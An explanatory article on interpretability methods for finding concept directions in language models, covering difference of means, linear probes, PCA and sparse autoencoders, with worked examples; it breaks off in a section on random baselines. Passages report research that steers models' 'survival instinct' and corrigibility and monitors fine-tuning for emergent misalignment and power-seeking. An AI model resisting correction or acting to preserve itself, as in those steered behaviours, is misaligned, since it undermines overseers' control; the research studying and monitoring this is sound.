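# Comparing methods for finding interpretable directions in neural network weights and activations

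## What a direction in a network is

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a long list of numbers. In many trained networks, a human concept, such as "this text is in French" or "the speaker is refusing a request", corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. The further the list lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, look for these directions because they make it possible to test for a concept with little computation while the model runs, and because pushing the numbers along them can change what the model does.

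Several methods find directions using a network's activations. Difference of means subtracts the average activations on inputs without the concept from the average on inputs with it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. A recursive feature machine trains a predictor for the concept and extracts the directions to which its predictions are most sensitive. Other methods use the network's weights instead of its activations.

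### Activations, weights and the residual stream

Most of the experiments that compare these methods use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes an output, and adds it to the stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

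An activation is the value of such a vector at one layer, for one token of one input, so it changes with every input. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that the layers multiply these vectors by. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same for every input.

A toy layer with two neurons shows how weights and activations interact. Suppose the residual stream holds h = (2, 1, 0). The layer's first matrix has one row per neuron, (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), so the first neuron receives 1×2 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 3 and the second receives −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 3 and 0. The second matrix has one column per neuron, (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), so the layer outputs 3×(0, 1, 1) + 0×(1, 0, −1) = (0, 3, 3). Adding this to h changes the residual stream to (2, 4, 3).

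The neuron reads along the direction of its row, (1, 1, 0), so it responds only to how far h extends that way. It writes along the direction of its column, (0, 1, 1), so whenever it fires, the layer pushes the stream that way. Weight matrices therefore contain directions too, in the same space as the activations. By convention a direction has length one, so (1, 1, 0) becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71, 0).

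### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. Most later work uses the form given in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Each feature, or property of the input, has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

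Early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", but this well-known result was inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. The survey also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false for at least some models. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot represent. This does not refute the weak version, which is nearly impossible to refute because anyone can treat a feature that isn't a direction as an exception.

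Lee and colleagues prefer to state the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. A network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers first used linear probes (small predictors that read a concept from activations) to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, and the probes were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead predicted whether the square held the current player's piece or the opponent's. The board was linearly readable under the second description, so a failed search for a direction may reflect a badly chosen label.

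### More concepts than dimensions

A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks do this by letting directions overlap a little. The overlap causes less interference when features are sparse, meaning that any given input contains only a few of them.

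Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

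The pentagon also shows the drawback, which they call interference. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbouring feature and −0.81 for the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and subtracting a small constant first also removes the 0.31 readings. This method fails when several features occur together and their interference adds up.

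Single neurons are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose the two axes of that plane are two neurons, and one corner of the pentagon points along the first axis. The first neuron then responds at 1 to that feature and at 0.31 to two unrelated features. Rotating the pentagon does not help, because there are five features and only two axes. In a real model, a neuron may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). There is even less reason to look at individual entries of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions at an angle to the axes.

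*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k out of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to read every feature off linearly, to a fixed accuracy. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound. A non-linear decoder would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions, and the gap between the two widens as more features are active together.

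### Detection and steering

A detector for a concept computes the inner product h·d of an activation vector h and the concept's direction d, and detects the concept when the result exceeds a threshold. For example, if h = (2, 1, 0) and d = (0.71, 0.71, 0), the inner product is about 2.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also called AUC), is a common score for detectors that does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher reading than a random example without it. If three texts with the concept read 5, 3 and 2, and two texts without it read 4 and 1, the text with the concept has the higher reading in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

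Steering replaces h with h + αd at one or more layers while the model generates text. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Because d has length one, adding αd at a layer changes the detection reading h·d there by exactly α, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

The strength needs tuning for each model. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 15 on one small model, 5 on another and −1 on a third. When they set the strength too high on the first model, it wrote "Paris Paris Paris".

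Since a steered model's output is free text, researchers often have a second language model, called a judge, score it. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, for instance, Shafran and Geva (2026) had a judge rate each output for how strongly it expressed the concept and how fluent it was, then took the harmonic mean of the two ratings. That mean is zero if either rating is zero, so gibberish scores zero even when it is on topic. The judge can make mistakes, and the quality of a steering score depends on the judge's instructions.

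### Why a good detector may steer badly

Detection needs only a correlation. If most of the French texts in a sample happen to be recipes, a direction that separates them from the English texts may track cooking. Even a direction that tracks the right concept may have no effect on the rest of the network. In the toy layer above, (1, −1, −1) is at right angles to both rows, so adding any multiple of it to h leaves both neurons' inputs unchanged. If the later layers were equally insensitive to it, a probe could perfectly detect a concept stored along this direction, but steering with it would have no effect. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that a model forms a representation from the claim that the model uses it, and a probe can support only the first.

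The vector that detects a feature can also differ from the one that adds it for a purely geometric reason: the directions of different features overlap. Garg and colleagues give each feature two vectors, one that the network adds when the feature is present and one that reads the feature back out. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) then reads "cat" perfectly, without picking up "happy". But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of "cat" and removes one unit of "happy", so steering with it would make the text less happy as well as more about cats. Garg and colleagues proved that a feature's writing and reading vectors can be almost at right angles, although the two must nearly coincide if both have length close to one and the readings are accurate.

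Shafran and Geva measured how much this matters in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 50 concepts. For a small push along d, the change in the total probability of a concept's words is approximately

σ(Jd) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jd).

Here J is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in h into changes in the model's scores for each possible next token, and r is a list with 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output overall. The second, responsiveness, is low when the context gives the concept's words almost no probability before the push. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours those words over others.

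In ordinary web text, low capacity alone cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness alone by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. Capacity was also scarce, since in a typical context the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the available dimensions. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to high-capacity directions, median steering scores rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. This suggests that ordinary probes had been using directions that predict the concept but have little effect on the output.

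Galeone and colleagues asked the model Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). A difference-of-means direction separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The direction that did produce refusals was a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7, so detecting invented places well and causing refusals did not go together. The test set had only 50 questions of each kind, and many of the invented names sound invented, so the detector may partly have picked up the sound of a name. However, one component of the model also separated obscure real places from famous ones almost perfectly, which is evidence against that explanation.

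In the same model, however, a single direction both detected whether the model would wrap its JSON output in code fences and, when applied strongly enough, removed the fences from every answer. Some concepts therefore have one direction that works for both detection and steering. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction did not help predict which concepts do. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports more success with a measure of how closely a concept already aligns with the model's output weights. Across 24 families of concepts, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

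### What to ask of each method

Difference of means, sparse autoencoders and recursive feature machines all start from activations. Two other approaches start from weights. One splits the weight matrices into components that each read along one direction and write along another, and the other adds a direction to the weights themselves. The starting point affects what a result can explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of activation directions describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, while the mechanism itself is in the weights.

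LoRA, which experiments often compare with steering, also changes weights. It is a form of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that freezes the original matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to them. At rank one, the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Its output always lies along a single direction, which researchers can test like any other.

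Five questions apply to every method:

- What data and labels does it need? Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, extracted directions from 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it needs a great many activations, and afterwards someone has to work out what its entries mean.
- Can it find concepts that nobody named in advance? A method that begins with labelled examples finds only what the labels describe.
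- How well do its directions detect the concept, on inputs that played no part in finding them?
- How well do they steer, at the best strength for each method?
- What else do they disturb? Hsu and colleagues steered models toward one task and then tested them on eleven. Performance on a broad instruction-following task barely moved, while some narrower tasks suffered much more, so a side-effect check that uses only broad tests can miss most of the damage.

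## Difference of means

Difference of means needs no training. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) calls it the de facto standard for making steering vectors, and researchers usually test newer methods against it.

### The procedure

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one set could instruct the model to agree with the user and the other to disagree where the user is wrong.
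2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activation at one layer. Common choices of token are the last one in the prompt, or all the tokens of the model's answer, averaged.
3. Average the activations within each set, giving μ₊ with the concept and μ₋ without it.
4. Subtract: δ = μ₊ − μ₋.
5. Divide by the length of δ to get the direction d = δ/‖δ‖.
6. To steer, try several strengths on new prompts and keep one that changes the behaviour without spoiling the text.

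Researchers usually repeat steps 2 to 5 at many layers and keep the layer where steering works best. The choice of token also matters. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that changing the token can determine whether steering works at all for a concept.

The strength needs tuning for each model partly because activation lengths differ greatly between models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found a roughly 80-fold range across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One remedy is to state the strength as a fraction of the average activation length at that layer. Some papers skip step 5 and multiply δ itself. A multiplier of 1 then shifts an activation by the whole gap between the two averages,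 which is a steering strength of ‖δ‖.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) introduced activation addition, in which each set contains a single prompt, sometimes a single word. The method subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's and adds the difference to the activations near the start of a new prompt. Adding the positive prompt's activations alone worked less well. However, the difference from a single pair is very noisy, because the two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one.

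Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair contained two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the answer letter that matched a behaviour and the other with the alternative letter. They subtracted the activations at the answer letter, averaged the differences across pairs, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Because every question appears with both answers, this vector equals the difference between the mean activations for matching and non-matching answers.

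"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tests seven behaviours in two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Steering had the largest effect at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion one. In the larger model, the average probability of the answer showing "survival instinct" on 50 new questions was 0.28 with the vector subtracted, 0.35 without steering and 0.63 with the vector added. For corrigibility (accepting correction or modification), the three figures were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. Steering barely changed sycophancy, and adding its vector lowered the average probability slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

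The vectors also changed free-form answers but hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test. Larger multipliers lowered the quality of the generated text, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of multipliers they used. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying difference of means to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They used the vectors to steer models, watch for changes in character during fine-tuning, and filter training data. Other groups have since repeated the method on more models and many more traits.

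*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) describes how to compute a persona vector for a trait such as "evil". A researcher writes a description of the trait, instructions that bring it out, and instructions that suppress it. The model answers ordinary questions under both kinds of instruction. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an "evil" answer recommends keeping the money. Twenty questions and five phrasings of the instruction give 100 answers per persona. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fall short on either. The persona vector is the average activation over the tokens of the remaining trait-expressing answers, minus the same average for the opposite answers.

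A model doesn't always follow the instruction, so without the filter, the "evil" average would include some polite refusals and some gibberish, which would shrink δ or change its direction.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from successive published training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining and still steered the finished chat model. The earliest had a cosine similarity (the inner product of two directions) of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, an angle of roughly 73°. That is far more agreement than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it means quite different directions can steer the same trait. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that a researcher has found the one direction a model uses for a concept.

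In the broadest test so far, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, then added each vector at multipliers from 0 to 2.5. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was neither. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were neither. They could not compute a vector for the remaining trait because gpt-oss-20b produced no positive examples of it.

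The gains depended heavily on the kind of trait. Scores for general traits such as sarcasm and hyperbole rose by an average of 21.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Scores for traits of a good software agent, such as resourcefulness, rose by only 3.8 and 2.4, largely because both models already showed them. These averages include layers where steering worked poorly, so a well-chosen layer would do better. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models tested. Zeng and colleagues found similar curves with another judge on three traits, which gives some reassurance about those traits but not about the other fifty.

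The best detection results come from a related method that uses activations from the last token of the prompt instead of the answer. Nghiem and colleagues used it to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They computed difference-of-means directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from 150 activations on each side. During fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. A small predictor, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, estimated the rate of misaligned answers from these seven shifts.

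The predictor had an AUROC of 0.989 on 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It also did better than versions that used random directions, principal components or sparse autoencoder features. Measuring drift along the main axis of change would not have been enough, because two runs of the same model had drifted equally far along it, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. These results are for classifying whole checkpoints using averages over many prompts, which is easier than classifying a single text.

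### Linear probes and PCA

A linear probe starts from the same labelled activations. Training, usually by logistic regression, looks for the weights w and the threshold that best predict the label. If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, the best linear classifier has

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ.

Difference of means leaves out Σ⁻¹. The two methods agree when the activations vary equally in every direction, and otherwise they usually differ.

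Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. To apply it to pairs of prompts, a researcher computes the difference δᵢ for each pair and finds the unit vector u that maximises the average of (u·δᵢ)². This average equals (u·δ)², where δ is the mean difference, plus the variance of the differences along u. Maximising the first term alone would give the difference of means, but the variance term shifts u towards anything else that varies between the members of a pair. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean, which would remove the (u·δ)² term, so that step has to be skipped.

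A two-dimensional example shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose the class means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so that δ = (2, 0), and the shared covariance matrix is [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Within each class, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The class means are 2 standard deviations apart along the difference-of-means direction, (1, 0).

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it can't separate them on its own. But it shares most of its noise with the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cancels much of that noise. The best linear classifier does this and points along (1, −0.8), about 39° from the difference of means. Along that vector, the means are still 2 apart, but the variance falls to 1 − 2×0.8×0.8 + 0.64 = 0.36. The standard deviation is then 0.6, which puts the classes 2/0.6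 = 3.33 standard deviations apart. If the classes are normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.99.

| Method | Direction | Angle from difference of means | Separation (standard deviations) | Change in second coordinate when steering raises the first by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 2.00 | 0 |
| Linear probe | (0.78, −0.62) | 39° | 3.33 | −1.6 |
| PCA on paired differences, mean kept | (0.94, 0.33) | 19° | 1.54 | +0.7 |
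| PCA on paired differences, mean removed | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 1.05 | +2.0 |

The PCA rows assume that the two members of a pair vary independently. Members of a closely matched pair would share much of their noise, which would bring the values in the third row closer to those in the first.

The last column shows the drawback of steering with the better classifier. If we start at the mean of the first class and move along the probe until the first coordinate reaches 2, we arrive at (2, −1.6), whereas the second class is centred on (2, 0). Because the coordinates are so strongly correlated, fewer than 3% of the examples in the second class lie that far out. Later layers would therefore receive an unusual activation, and any other concept that depends on the second coordinate would change as well.

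In real models, logistic regression and difference of means sometimes find almost identical directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosine similarities between the two of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The similarity of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37°, close to the one in the example, and occurred where the two classes overlapped most.

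PCA can also come close to the difference of means. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made vectors for hundreds of roles, such as "consultant" and "ghost", in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They ran PCA across the role vectors rather than on pairs, and the first principal component seemed to separate the models' usual assistant character from everything else. They also subtracted the average role vector from the assistant's average activation. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer and steered about equally well. They recommend the subtraction because the first component in another model may not correspond to the same concept.

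### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met the same problem earlier. They train linear classifiers to tell from many sensors what a person is seeing or doing, and a large weight does not necessarily mean that the sensor picks up relevant brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a classifier may give weight to a source with no relevant signal purely to cancel noise which that source shares with another. The second coordinate in the example is such a source.

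Haufe and colleagues (2014) therefore distinguished filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern is the way the data change when the signal changes. In the example, the filter is (1, −0.8) and the pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix Σ gives the pattern, up to scale. Here Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along (1, 0).

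*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that difference of means is the pattern and the least-squares probe is the filter, if the concept varies independently of everything else in the data. This explains why a probe can be better for detecting the concept, while difference of means is better for making an activation look as though the concept were present. Garg and colleagues' reading and writing vectors differ in a similar way, but their reading vector cancels another feature instead of noise.

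The distinction also matters for removing a concept. In the example, deleting the (1, 0) component makes the class means equal, so no linear classifier can separate the classes. Deleting the component along the filter leaves the means 1.25 apart in the remaining direction, where a new classifier could still separate the classes by 0.94 standard deviations.

Fel and colleagues also place the methods in one family, in which each method finds the unit vector u that maximises R²V^γ for a different value of γ. Here R² is the squared correlation between the label and an activation's position along u, and V is the variance of the activations along u. Setting γ = 0 gives the least-squares probe, and γ = 1 gives difference of means. Very large values of γ give the first principal component of the activations, which ignores the labels.

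Fel and colleagues tested the family on bird photographs in which every land bird appeared on a land background and every water bird on water. An ordinary classifier trained on these can rely on the background instead of the bird. To prevent this, they penalised the classifier for sensitivity to the background's direction in a vision model's activations, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalising the direction at γ = 0 gave about 61% with a linear classifier and 63% with a non-linear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell again as the direction approached the principal component. Difference of means was on the plateau, though the non-linear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5. This is good evidence that the pattern is closer than the filter to what the classifier relies on, at least for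 one concept in one vision model.

A pattern can still be a poor steering direction if later layers respond to it weakly or in an unwanted way, as in Galeone and colleagues' experiment with invented places.

### A worst-case guarantee

Labels may be wrong, or the model's concept may differ slightly from the researcher's. Belrose (2023) proved that difference of means is, in a particular sense, the safest choice in this situation.

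Suppose the model's own version of the concept is a linear function of the activation, β·h + α, with β unknown, and that this function predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. Belrose first proved that β must then have a positive inner product with the difference of means δ. If the inner product were zero or negative, the function would on average be no higher on the positive examples than on the negative ones, so it could not beat a constant guess under any standard classification loss. Conversely, any β with a positive inner product with δ beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling and shifting.

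Adding a positive multiple of δ therefore always moves the model's concept in the intended direction, while adding any other direction moves it the wrong way for some permitted β. In the two-dimensional example, β could be (1, 2). A step of (1, 0) then raises the concept by 1, but a step of (1, −0.8), the better classifier, changes it by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

The proof guarantees only the sign of the effect, so the effect could be tiny. If β were known, the best steering direction would be β. The proof also assumes that the concept is linear and doesn't account for what later layers do with the change, so it doesn't guarantee that the model's output will change.

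### Confounds and missing differences

Difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, intended or not. In Panickssery and colleagues' data, activations always clustered by whether the answer was "A" or "B". If "A" had been the answer matching the target behavior in most pairs, the vector would partly have represented the letter "A".

Kocielnik and colleagues measured such a confound. They made steering vectors for risk-taking in four models and tested them on two gambling games and two questionnaires. Vectors from direct instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible, changed the results of both the games and the questionnaires. But those instructions also favour large numbers. When they removed the parts of the vectors that lay along directions for such surface cues, only 32% of the effect on the games remained. Some of the removed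 effect may have been real risk-taking, since choosing a larger number in a card-flipping game is taking a risk.

The vectors' effects also depended on the source of the contrast. Vectors from descriptions of personality, including a persona vector for a bold risk-taker, clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not clearly change behaviour in the games in any of 40. Vectors from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but their effects on the questionnaires were weak and inconsistent, and they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game. A persona vector may therefore change how a model describes itself without changing how it acts, and a judge given only conversational answers wouldn't detect this.

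Like any method that starts from labelled examples, difference of means also cannot reveal a trait that nobody thought to write prompts for.

The method finds nothing when the two averages coincide, even if the activations differ in some other way, as in an example in the section on recursive feature machines. By Belrose's first result, a linear probe also fails in this case, because no β can have a positive inner product with a δ of zero. Fel and colleagues created this case in a vision model by equalising the average activations for land and water backgrounds at one layer. A newly trained linear probe then reached an AUROC of only 0.59, while a non-linear one stayed above 0.98. With a limited number of prompts, the two averages never match exactly, so the calculation still returns a vector, and normalising it makes pure noise look like any other direction. Testing the vector on new prompts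 against random directions of the same length shows whether it is more than noise.

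## Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions at once from unlabelled activations. Unlike difference of means, it does not start from a named concept.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations from one layer of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. The SAE's first layer, the encoder, converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and the value of feature i is

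fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, and bᵢ is a learned offset that sets how far h must extend along eᵢ before the feature becomes active. Each feature also has a decoder direction dᵢ. The decoder multiplies each dᵢ by its feature's value and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the directions and offsets to minimise the average, over a very large number of activations, of

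‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term is the error in reconstructing h. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, training could reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ in proportion.

The penalty also makes the SAE's feature activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose h lies exactly along one decoder direction of length one, at strength 2. If that feature has activation f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2, so the activation is λ/2 below the true strength.

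The TopK variant drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of activations, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU instead learns a separate threshold for each feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the small language model GPT-2, a TopK SAE with 64 active features captured 89% of the variance in the activations, while a ReLU SAE with about as many active features captured 83%.

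### Three directions in two dimensions

An SAE's dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. For example, an SAE for a two-dimensional activation could have three decoder directions, 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Its encoder could use the same three directions, with all offsets at zero.

For the activation (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder outputs 2×(1, 0), which equals the original activation. By symmetry, the SAE also reconstructs any activation along either of the other two directions, using one feature each time. Three concepts can therefore fit into two dimensions if only one is present at a time.

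If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the SAE reconstructs (0.25, 0.43), half the original activation. This interference comes from superposition. It is milder in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the directions in a large dictionary can be much closer to perpendicular.

### Labelling a feature and steering with it

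Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A second model is then given only this description and predicts which new passages activate the feature. The accuracy of its predictions is the feature's automatic interpretability score. This procedure tests only whether the label predicts which inputs activate the feature, not whether it describes the feature's effect on the output of the model being studied.

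Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The encoder direction, with its offset, determines when the feature is active, so it is the one to use for detection. The decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation, so it is the one to add when steering. Researchers often start training with the two equal, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes as starting each feature with matching "detector" and "writer" directions. The two can then diverge during training, for the same reasons that a reading vector can differ from a writing vector and a filter from a pattern.

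The simplest way to steer with feature i is to add αdᵢ to the activation, as with any other direction. Clamping instead holds the feature's value at a chosen number c. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) does this by splitting each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changing the one feature in the reconstruction, and adding the error back unchanged. This is equivalent to adding (c − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation, so the amount added is smaller on tokens where the feature is already active.

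### Claude 3 Sonnet

Before 2024, researchers had found interpretable SAE features mainly in small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. Templeton's team at Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

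The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. They usually had to push features beyond their normal range to get interesting results, but values around 100 times the maximum produced nonsense.

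A feature for errors in code received a more thorough test. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on divisions by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Steering the feature in both directions had the effects expected from its label. Clamping it high made the model report an error in a program that had none, and clamping it to a negative value made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

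The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. More common concepts were more likely to have their own feature, and the chance passed one half at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need an SAE with about a billion live features to have an even chance of getting its own.

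Templeton and colleagues also compared feature steering with difference of means on seven examples in which feature steering had worked and one or two texts had been enough to find the feature. For each, they computed a few-shot steering vector (a difference of means from very few examples) from the same texts and tuned its strength by hand. The vectors worked as well as the features for gender bias and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

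This result does not show that features are better for steering in general. The comparison used only examples where the feature had already worked, so it could not include a case in which the vector succeeded and the feature failed. It also tested difference of means where that method is weakest, with only one or two texts on each side. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do as well or better with more examples. They think the main value of features is in revealing, without labels, abstractions that nobody had thought to specify. For instance, a feature for internal conflict became active in one of their experiments on deception, which they say they might not have predicted.

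### Random baselines

Scores for interpretability and steering are evidence that an SAE has learned something about the model only if an SAE that has learned much less scores lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by stopping part of the SAE from learning. They built three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training.
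- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder directions, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

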